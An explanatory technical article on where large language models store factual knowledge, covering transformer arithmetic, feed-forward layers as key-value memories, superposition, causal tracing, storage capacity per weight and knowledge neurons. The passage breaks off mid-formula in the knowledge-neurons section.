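# Where large language models keep what they know: reading weights, locating stored facts, and what government buyers can see

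## What a model's weights are, and what it means to locate knowledge in them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies this way, one piece at a time. The program's output depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by a training process rather than written by hand. These weights lead a model to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find out which weights are responsible and how.

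Knowledge was easy to locate in older language software. ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), a primer for policymakers from a US advocacy group, contrasts language models with WordNet, a database from 1995 in which people recorded by hand that "car" and "automobile" are synonyms. Anyone can open the entry to see why WordNet links the two words. A language model also links them, along with much else, but it has no entry where a reader can look up the link.

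### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "The capital of France is" makes five. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The length of the list is the model's width. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models released for research. The one with 6.9 billion weights has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it takes this prompt through 32 rounds of processing as five lists of 4,096 numbers.

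The running vector for each token is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the steps like this, with h for the vectors that enter the layer:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Each layer can only add to the vector, so it cancels something by adding its opposite. The final vector therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added, and a researcher can ask how far any one addition pushed the model towards "Paris".

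Attention moves information between tokens. The model predicts the next token from the vector at "is", which starts with no information about France, so attention has to supply that information. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. A head computes a query from the vector at "is" and a key from the vector at each of the five tokens, multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and turns the scores into shares that sum to one. It also computes a value vector for each token, averages the values using the shares as weights, and adds the result to the stream at "is". If "France" has a share of 0.8, most of that result comes from the vector at "France".

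The feed-forward layer (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. One matrix turns the 4,096 numbers into a longer list, often four times as long. A simple function such as ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, and another matrix turns the list back into 4,096 numbers:

FeedForward(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons. Much of the evidence on factual recall points to feed-forward layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examines a model in which country names still outrank their capitals at the end of layer 9. The feed-forward part of layer 10 then adds a vector that moves the capitals above the countries for the first time.

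The unembedding matrix W comes after the last layer and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the final vector gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this step as p = softmax(W · LN(h)), where h is the last layer's output and LN rescales it.

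In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) traced this movement of information between tokens in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers and a width of 2,560. They gave the model five examples of countries and their capitals, then asked about Russia, but replaced the vector for "Russia" with the one the model had computed for "Japan" in a matching prompt. The model answered "Tokyo" when they made the swap at layer 21 or earlier, and "Moscow" when they made it at layer 22 or later. By layer 22, the later tokens already contained the answer, so changing the country's vector no longer affected it.

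### Weights, activations and the absence of labels

The vectors, attention shares and neuron values in that walk-through are activations. The model computes them anew for each prompt, and they differ between France and Japan. The matrices consist of weights, which stay the same for every prompt. Anything a trained model retains about France between prompts is therefore in the weights, but most interpretability tools examine activations. *Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, a company that studies weights directly, explains that reading activations shows the inputs and outputs of computations but does not explain the computation in between.

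A large language model can have billions of weights. A feed-forward layer with width 4,096 and inner width 16,384 has two matrices of 4,096 × 16,384 = 67,108,864 weights each, or about 134 million together. Thirty-two such layers have about 4.3 billion. Attention adds four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices per layer, or another 2.1 billion weights across all 32 layers. The total, 6.442 billion, is within 0.03% of the 6.444 billion that Biderman and colleagues list for their 6.9-billion-parameter model without its embedding tables. The difference comes from small additive terms such as b₁ and b₂.

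Many newer models use three matrices per feed-forward layer, or divide the layer into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses experts. Its feed-forward layers hold 114.71 of its 116.83 billion weights, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and a single token uses 5.13 billion weights in all. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to date.

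None of these numbers is labeled, because neither the developers nor the training procedure sets aside a weight for a particular subject, such as France. Training starts from random values. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have improved the predictions, and makes a small adjustment to all the weights at once. The Pythia models went through 143,000 such steps, each on about 2.1 million tokens. A sentence about Paris shares its batch with computer code and court opinions, and the adjustment it causes changes weights that the model also uses for those.

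There is no good answer to what a single number in an embedding, such as the 1,203rd, stands for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could multiply the embedding vectors by an invertible matrix, reverse the change in the weights applied to them, and get a model with different numbers that behaves identically. Training is more likely to align neurons with meaningful properties, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

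### Features, superposition and simpler parts

Individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The dot product of a vector with a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

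Superposition means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. Three arrows of length 1 start at the centre of a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for a feature. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the others. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so two numbers can represent three features without loss when only one is present at a time. But when all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the vector is (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

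Packing more features than dimensions into a network is useful when the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

Large models may do the same, though this is still a hypothesis. If they do, one neuron will take part in many unrelated facts, and switching it off will disturb all of them. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with mixed responses can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues show that rotating two perfectly separate features by 45 degrees is enough to make both neurons respond to both features.

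A transcoder is a much wider substitute for a feed-forward layer, meant to undo the packing in it. Researchers train it to produce the same output from the same input, with a penalty on activity so that only a few of its units are active at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) computed which tokens most strongly drive one such unit in the small model GPT-2. The top tokens were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, so the unit responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. They also picked 50 units at random from a transcoder for a 410-million-weight model and found a clear pattern in 41. However, a transcoder only imitates the original layer, which may compute the same output differently.

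Researchers can also split the weight matrices themselves into simpler pieces. The simplest is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2) turns any vector (a, b) into (3, 1) multiplied by a + 2b. In a language model, a piece like this might respond to "France" and output "Paris". Goodfire looks for rank-one pieces that add up to the original weights. By its criterion, removing a good piece should not harm the model's responses to prompts that don't need the knowledge in that piece.

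Ablation means switching off or removing part of a model to see what changes. A researcher sets the output of a neuron, a head or a whole layer to zero and reruns the prompt. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 90% to 5%, that part mattered for this prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to substitute the part's average output over many texts, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

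### Four meanings of "the fact is located here"

A researcher who announces the location of a fact may have shown any of four things.

| Claim about a part of the model | Test | With France and Paris |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is readable here | Decode the activations at this point | Applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer gives "Paris" |
| Restoring this part restores the answer | Spoil the prompt, then put back one original activation | "France" is garbled, and one restored vector brings "Paris" back |
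| Changing this part changes the answer | Overwrite an activation, or edit weights | The model now answers "Tokyo" |
| Removing this part removes the fact | Ablate it and ask in several ways | No phrasing produces "Paris" |

Causal tracing is a well-known form of the restoring test. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) illustrates it with the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The method runs the model once with the subject, "Space Needle", corrupted, then searches for the internal states that bring "Seattle" back.

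The four tests measure different things, rather than providing stronger and weaker evidence for a single thing. A part of the model can pass one test and fail another for ordinary reasons.

A vector can contain information that has no effect on the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that the nesting depth of brackets could be decoded from the activations, but ablating it did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets. Zahedi and colleagues found something similar with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" is readable at the token "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last token too. Across 40 pairs of such questions, swapping in another state at the city token produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same swap at the last token did so at most 8% of the time. In the Dallas example,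 it made the model answer with the name of a state, California, instead of a capital.

Restoring a part and removing it give different results when parts work together or stand in for each other. Suppose, following Heimersheim and Nanda, that "Paris" requires both part A and part B. Restoring A alone on a spoiled prompt does nothing, because B is still spoiled, but removing A on a healthy prompt destroys the answer. Now suppose that either part is enough. Restoring A brings "Paris" back, and removing A changes nothing, because B still supplies it. Real models have such backups. Some attention heads become active only after a researcher ablates another head, and in one measurement they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) raises the same concern about experts, that an ablation that fails to remove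 an answer may only mean that the model reached it by a redundant path.

Swapping a part's output between two prompts tests the difference between its two outputs, while ablation tests its whole output on one prompt. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. For example, a part might raise the score of every city name by the same amount after "France" and after "Japan". Swapping its output between the two prompts would have no effect, but ablating it may well stop the model from answering "Paris", even though the part contains nothing about France.

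Finding an activation that carries a fact also doesn't identify the weights that store it. A vector that a researcher restores at layer 20 comes from a clean run and reflects the computation of all the earlier layers, so the fact could be stored in the weights of any of them. The best layer for restoring may differ from the best layer for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared how well restoring and editing worked across layers in two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, and found a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common habit of describing a successful intervention as the discovery of *the* mechanism. Such an intervention shows that changing one component is enough to shift the output, but other components may have the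 same effect, and the model may not need the one that was changed.

### Facts and behaviours

Facts are easier to locate than behaviours such as refusing a request. A fact fits into a triple, (France, capital, Paris), with a subject that researchers can swap and a right answer whose probability they can read directly from the model's output. A refusal has no such subject or single right answer. The model can word it in many ways, and it may take a sentence or two to become clear. Researchers therefore have to measure how often the model refuses across a set of prompts, so the location they find depends partly on which prompts they use. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for tracing a computation explain a single output token and have trouble with anything that unfolds over many.

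Researchers can make a model refuse more or less by strengthening or suppressing a single direction in its residual stream. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make the direction the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. A learned behaviour such as refusal can also hide a stored fact. A model that has learned to decline questions about France may still hold (France, capital, Paris) in its weights, but someone who tested only its answers would conclude that the fact was gone.

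## How feed-forward layers store and return a fact

If a model holds (France, capital, Paris) in its weights, most researchers would look for it first in the feed-forward layers. Their arithmetic resembles a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made the resemblance explicit by writing the layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

This is the feed-forward formula from the previous section with different letters and without the additive terms. x is a token's vector, f is ReLU, and every neuron has one row in K (its key) and one row in V (its value). The dot product of x with a key measures how well the input matches that key. The layer applies ReLU to each dot product, multiplies each neuron's value by the result, and adds up the products. An input that matches key 7 at strength 2, key 90 at strength 0.5 and no other key produces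 2v₇ + 0.5v₉₀.

Geva and colleagues examined what keys match in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, collected the 25 training passages that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned wording, such as a key that matched passages ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, more patterns concerned subject matter, such as TV shows.

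The values were harder to interpret than the keys. The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to find which next token it most favoured, then checked whether that token followed the passage that best matched the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%), but most values still had no such match.

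A typical input activates 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, so the layer sums hundreds of values rather than retrieving a fact from one neuron. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still finds only a small gap in interpretability between these values and the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as many features, only a few of them active at a time.

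### A memory small enough to work by hand

A single matrix can also store facts, and a tiny one shows how facts disturb one another. Let the key k₁ = (1, 0) stand for "capital of France" and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for "capital of Japan". Let v₁ = (1, 0) stand for Paris and v₂ = (0, 1) for Tokyo. Each fact becomes a rank-one matrix, and the memory is their sum:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

This W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by a query returns every value, scaled by the dot product of its key with the query:

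Wk₁ = (k₁·k₁)v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ = v₁ + 0.6v₂

The query for France returns Paris plus 0.6 times Tokyo, because the two keys overlap. Paris has the larger weight, so the memory still answers "Paris". If we add a third fact with the key k₃ = (0.6, −0.8), say "largest city on Honshu", whose answer is also Tokyo, the query for France returns v₁ + 1.2v₂ and the memory answers "Tokyo". The other two queries still correctly return "Tokyo", each with a weight of 0.72 against 0.6 for Paris. Storing the third fact makes the answer for France wrong, even though the France term is still in the sum.

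Keys at right angles would not interfere, but a plane has room for only two of them. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096, and for far more if small overlaps are acceptable, since the dot product of two random directions there is typically about 1/64. ReLU also reduces interference. If each key has its own neuron and the layer subtracts 0.6 from every match before applying ReLU, the query for France returns only 0.4v₁. But this takes one neuron per fact, and each neuron in a layer of width 4,096 has 8,192 weights.

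### From a name to an answer

In the toy memory, each key stood for a whole question. In a real prompt, the subject and the relation arrive as separate tokens, and the model has to combine them. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) do this. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

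The first experiment blocked the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token in earlier layers than information about the subject.

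By that time the subject's vector has changed a great deal. The researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the vector at the subject's last token and looked at the 50 top-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%. Switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

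Recall in these models thus takes three steps. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes to the vector at "Music", the last token takes in "is owned by", and attention then uses the relation to extract "Apple". In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last token whose top-scoring token was the final answer. Feed-forward layers did this in 31.3%. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the extraction is a real selection. These scores and ranks rely on the unembedding matrix, which gives only an approximate reading of middle layers and a worse one of early layers.

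Attention heads carry facts from place to place, but some also have weights that map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Geva and colleagues found such a head in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), some heads extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for something else, and the final answer is the sum of several such contributions.

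### The lookup itself

Most of the attributes come out of the weights in the early feed-forward layers, and researchers understand that step least. *Fact Finding* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, narrowed the problem to 1,500 athletes and three sports in Pythia 2.8B. When the prompt is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention in layers 0 and 1 brings "Michael" to the token "Jordan". Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers then move the sport to the last token. Given only the sum of the vectors for the first and last names, the five feed-forward layers produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

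To link a player's full name to basketball, the feed-forward layers need something like a logical AND of the first name and surname. If "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan" each simply added a little evidence for basketball, the model would also treat "Michael Duncan" as a basketball player. Google DeepMind tested two ideas about how the layers compute this AND.

Two experiments counted against the idea that single neurons each recognize an athlete's full name and return everything the model has stored about that athlete. Such a neuron could compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 for "Michael" and b is 1 for "Jordan", which equals 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. Neurons like this would work side by side, but accuracy dropped when the team cut the connections between the five layers, which means that later layers build on earlier ones. The team also measured how much each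 neuron mattered for each of nine facts about Michael Jordan. For nearly every pair of facts, how much a neuron mattered for one had little correlation with how much it mattered for the other.

The other idea came from hash functions, which turn an input into an arbitrary-looking code. The first layers would scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, and later layers would look the code up. The scrambled codes would contain no information about the sport. But the linear classifier could already read some information about the sport in the layers that were supposed to be scrambling names, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Early layers may still scramble names while also adding some information about the sport, and the team found this looser version very hard to falsify.

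The one readable neuron, in layer 5, is more active for baseball players. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responds to "External" in "External Links".

The team could not explain how the weights of layers 2 to 6 encode which sport each athlete plays. It gave up after six or seven months of full-time work, suspecting that there may be nothing to understand. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone infer that George Brett plays baseball. The model therefore has no general rule to learn in training, and any weights that return the right sport will do, even if they have no interpretable structure. The choice of task may have contributed to the failure, since the five layers have about 50,000 neurons and the team tested them on only 1,500 facts.

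### How much a weight can hold

Information theory sets a minimum on the number of weights needed to store a set of facts, even when the facts are tangled together. Suppose a model must answer K unrelated questions, each with V possible answers. There are V^K possible sets of answers, and telling them apart takes K · log₂V bits. A million questions with 1,024 possible answers each need ten million bits. If every weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights has to grow at least in proportion to K log V, whatever the design of the model.

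Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of information trained models store per weight. They invented up to ten million people and gave them random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. These attributes amount to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They then trained models of 1 million to 500 million weights on biographies in varied wording, and calculated the stored bits from the probabilities the models gave to the correct names and attributes. For a university chosen from 300, a model that is certain of the right one has stored about 8.2 bits (log₂300), while a model that assigns equal probability to all 300 has stored none.

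After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models held at least 2 bits per weight, and none held more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best held about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. Models without any feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, which is evidence against the view that only those layers store facts. After 100 exposures, though, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

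*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings of 64 tokens instead of biographies. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carries 11 bits, which gives each string 704 bits and no pattern a model could learn. A model's predictions can be used to compress text, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorised. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off, at 25.1 million bits for a model with 6.86 million weights, or the content of about 36,000 strings. Across models, the average was 3.51 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6.

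Neither paper isolates the reason for the gap between 2 and 3.6, but differences between the studies probably contribute. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their models also use weights to learn English sentences and to connect a fact with its many wordings. Morris and colleagues count everything in strings that are the same each time the model sees them. Their models, which had at most 20 million weights, also trained on 2,048 strings per step for a million steps, which repeats each string in a set of 36,000 about 57,000 times.

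For a model with 8 billion weights, the estimates imply the following:

| What the model stores | Bits per weight | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte |
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes |

At 2 bits per weight, the model has room for about 336 million of the invented biographies, excluding names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would also fit. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is more relevant to copying. At that rate, a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues mention, could keep one bit for every 520 tokens, so it cannot have memorised most of its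 training text word for word.

Real models probably store fewer facts than this. In one test by Allen-Zhu and Li, useful text made up an eighth of the training tokens and the rest was junk. Capacity for the useful facts, each seen 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start limited the drop to a factor of 2.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026, a different Li) asked 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, up to 1,400 increasingly obscure questions. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. For models divided into experts, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token, as one would expect if different experts store different facts. Newer models did not recall measurably more than older models of the same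 size, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. These results fit a fixed limit on how much each weight can store, but quiz scores are not enough to determine whether that limit is 2 bits or 3.6.

### Layers built to store facts

The number of weights that trained models use to store facts is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. They could not be this efficient if each neuron stored only one fact. At 2 bits per weight, a neuron with 8,192 weights can hold about 16,000 bits, while identifying one capital out of 200 takes fewer than 8. Some theorists have therefore calculated a layer's weights directly from a list of facts, without training, to find an arrangement that is as efficient.

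*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) combines memories like the toy one above and gets near the minimum. However, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that the earlier paper's guarantee for the feed-forward version misses the minimum by a factor of up to (log F)¹¹ for F facts. In their own layer, an encoder turns each key into a short code, and a decoder expands the code into an output vector. In tests, this layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the older construction.

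The layer's output only has to score higher with the right value than with any other, and outputting the stored value itself can fail to do this. Suppose two values point in the same direction, with lengths 1 and 2, and the shorter one is correct. If the layer outputs the shorter vector, the right value scores 1 and the wrong value scores 2. If it outputs the opposite vector, the right value scores −1 and the wrong value scores −2, so the right value scores higher.

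Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, return to the sum of rank-one pieces ("Hebbian" is the name for memories of that form). Their layer is

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where A and G are random matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and B comes straight from the facts. The layer approximately squares the overlap between the query and each key. In the toy memory, 0.6 becomes 0.36. With all three facts stored, the query for France now returns v₁ + 0.72v₂ instead of v₁ + 1.2v₂, and Paris wins again.

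How far the right answer leads its closest rival is the margin. For keys and values that point evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (m·d))

with F facts, m neurons, width d and a constant C. The 1 comes from the fact the query asks for, and the square root is the disturbance from all the others. The number of weights grows with m·d, so a layer can take on almost proportionally more facts as it grows. Keys or values that cluster together, as they do in real models, reduce the margin.

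Inside a transformer, a feed-forward layer must score the correct answer well above the alternatives, because attention mixes in other tokens and distorts the key the layer receives. Garcia and colleagues inserted layers that returned the correct answer to every clean query, but the transformer still made mistakes until this margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues also report a trade-off between how much a layer stores and how well a transformer can use it.

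Both papers also replaced the entire feed-forward layer of a small transformer with one that stored different facts. In the 2025 experiments, the transformer gave the new answers, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%. But that transformer had a single layer, which held a known list of facts. The feed-forward layers of a pretrained model also do other work, which a swap would destroy.

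Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer with one set of neurons can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this kind. The proof works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, whether or not the layer learned anything from them, so it falls short of confirming the key-value account. It offers a way to analyse a layer that stores facts, but it cannot show that a particular trained layer stores them.

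### Facts in the embeddings

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the feed-forward layer selects a fact instead of looking it up. Many earlier constructions give each subject a random embedding, the vector a model starts from for a token. Real models learn their embeddings, and a learned embedding can contain the answers. The vector for France, for example, could be the sum of parts for Paris, the French language and the euro. The feed-forward layer would then only have to select the part that matches the relation.

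For N subjects and R relations, this works with a width proportional to R log N. The information-theoretic minimum still applies. The total number of weights is about the same as before, but most are now in the embedding table.

To test whether training arrives at this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, a width of 128 was enough when the model could learn its embeddings, but the model needed 512 when the researchers froze the embeddings at random values. In the models with learned embeddings, a linear map could read each attribute from the subject's embedding almost perfectly.

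In their most direct test, they froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts, and rewrote only the subjects' embeddings to contain the new answers. The unchanged feed-forward layer then answered many questions about the new facts, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done.

When models were too narrow to store all their facts, between 78% and 84% of their errors gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, as if a model asked for the capital of France had answered "euro". By chance, the share would be 0.37%. It is not yet known whether the false answers of large models follow the same pattern.

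The scheme requires much more capacity when a question chains several facts and the model must answer in one pass. For "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", the model needs either an embedding with room for every two-step answer (256 for 16 relations) or a much wider feed-forward layer. If it first writes the wife's name, it can look up her embedding and needs no more room than for a single step.

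Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the predicted structure in pretrained models. They took facts from Wikipedia that three models of 1 to 14 billion weights could recall, and trained a linear map to predict the answer from the vector at the subject's last token. At the best layer, the map's first choice was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The facts can therefore be read from that vector, but this does not establish that the models use them in this form.

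The readings were best about three-quarters of the way through the models and much weaker at the embeddings. That fits the three-step account, in which the subject's vector gains attributes as it passes through the layers. It also narrows the dispute. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens and has no embedding of its own, so earlier layers must assemble a vector for him, and Google DeepMind could not explain that lookup. The geometric account may describe what later layers do with the vector, but it does not explain how the earlier ones build it.

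### From toy models to trained ones

A construction proves that a certain arrangement of weights is possible and shows how many weights it needs. This helps rule out ideas such as models achieving their measured capacity with one neuron per fact. It cannot show which of several efficient arrangements training produces, and small changes to the setup can change which one it produces. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, freezing the embeddings forced the facts into the remaining weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's models without feed-forward layers stored facts in the attention layers.

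Pretrained models seem to vary as well. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened separately on attention and feed-forward layers in several model families. In GPT-type models, early feed-forward layers were key to storing facts, in line with the three-step account. In models based on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, factual recall depended more on attention. Most of the detailed work on recall used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, so its findings may not apply to newer designs.

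## Finding a fact by intervening on the model, and testing the result by editing

The three-step account of recall describes how facts in general move through a model. Someone who wants to correct one particular fact also has to know which layer or neurons it depends on. Researchers have looked for these places mainly by changing activations, and have then tested their findings by editing the weights there.

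### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known procedure. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and leaves the other tokens alone. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, which is usually enough to lose the answer.
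3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the vector at one token and one layer with the vector saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute with this mixture.

Two differences in the probability P of "Seattle" summarise the result:

Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

Indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Anand, in *Where are facts stored in Large Language Models?*, gives an example in round numbers. If "Seattle" has a probability of 90% in the clean run, 30% in the corrupted run and 50% after restoring one vector, the total effect is 60 percentage points and that vector's indirect effect is 20. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of each vector's indirect effect.

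Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring vectors at the last token of the prompt in the last layers helped a great deal, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from there. Restoring vectors at the last token of the subject in the middle layers also helped a great deal. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

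That vector contains everything the earlier layers added to it, so the researchers also restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They then restored a clean vector while keeping that token's feed-forward outputs frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now did little, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. The low-layer vectors therefore act through the feed-forward layers above them. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern.

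From this, Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) similarly reports that, in a two-layer toy model, tracing gave a higher score to the first feed-forward layer than to the second.

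Traces of single facts vary more than averages show. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to "Paris" to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the peak of one trace is not a reliable guide to where the fact is stored.

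### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for something smaller than a layer. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, and they scored every neuron for its contribution to the right answer:

Attribution = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

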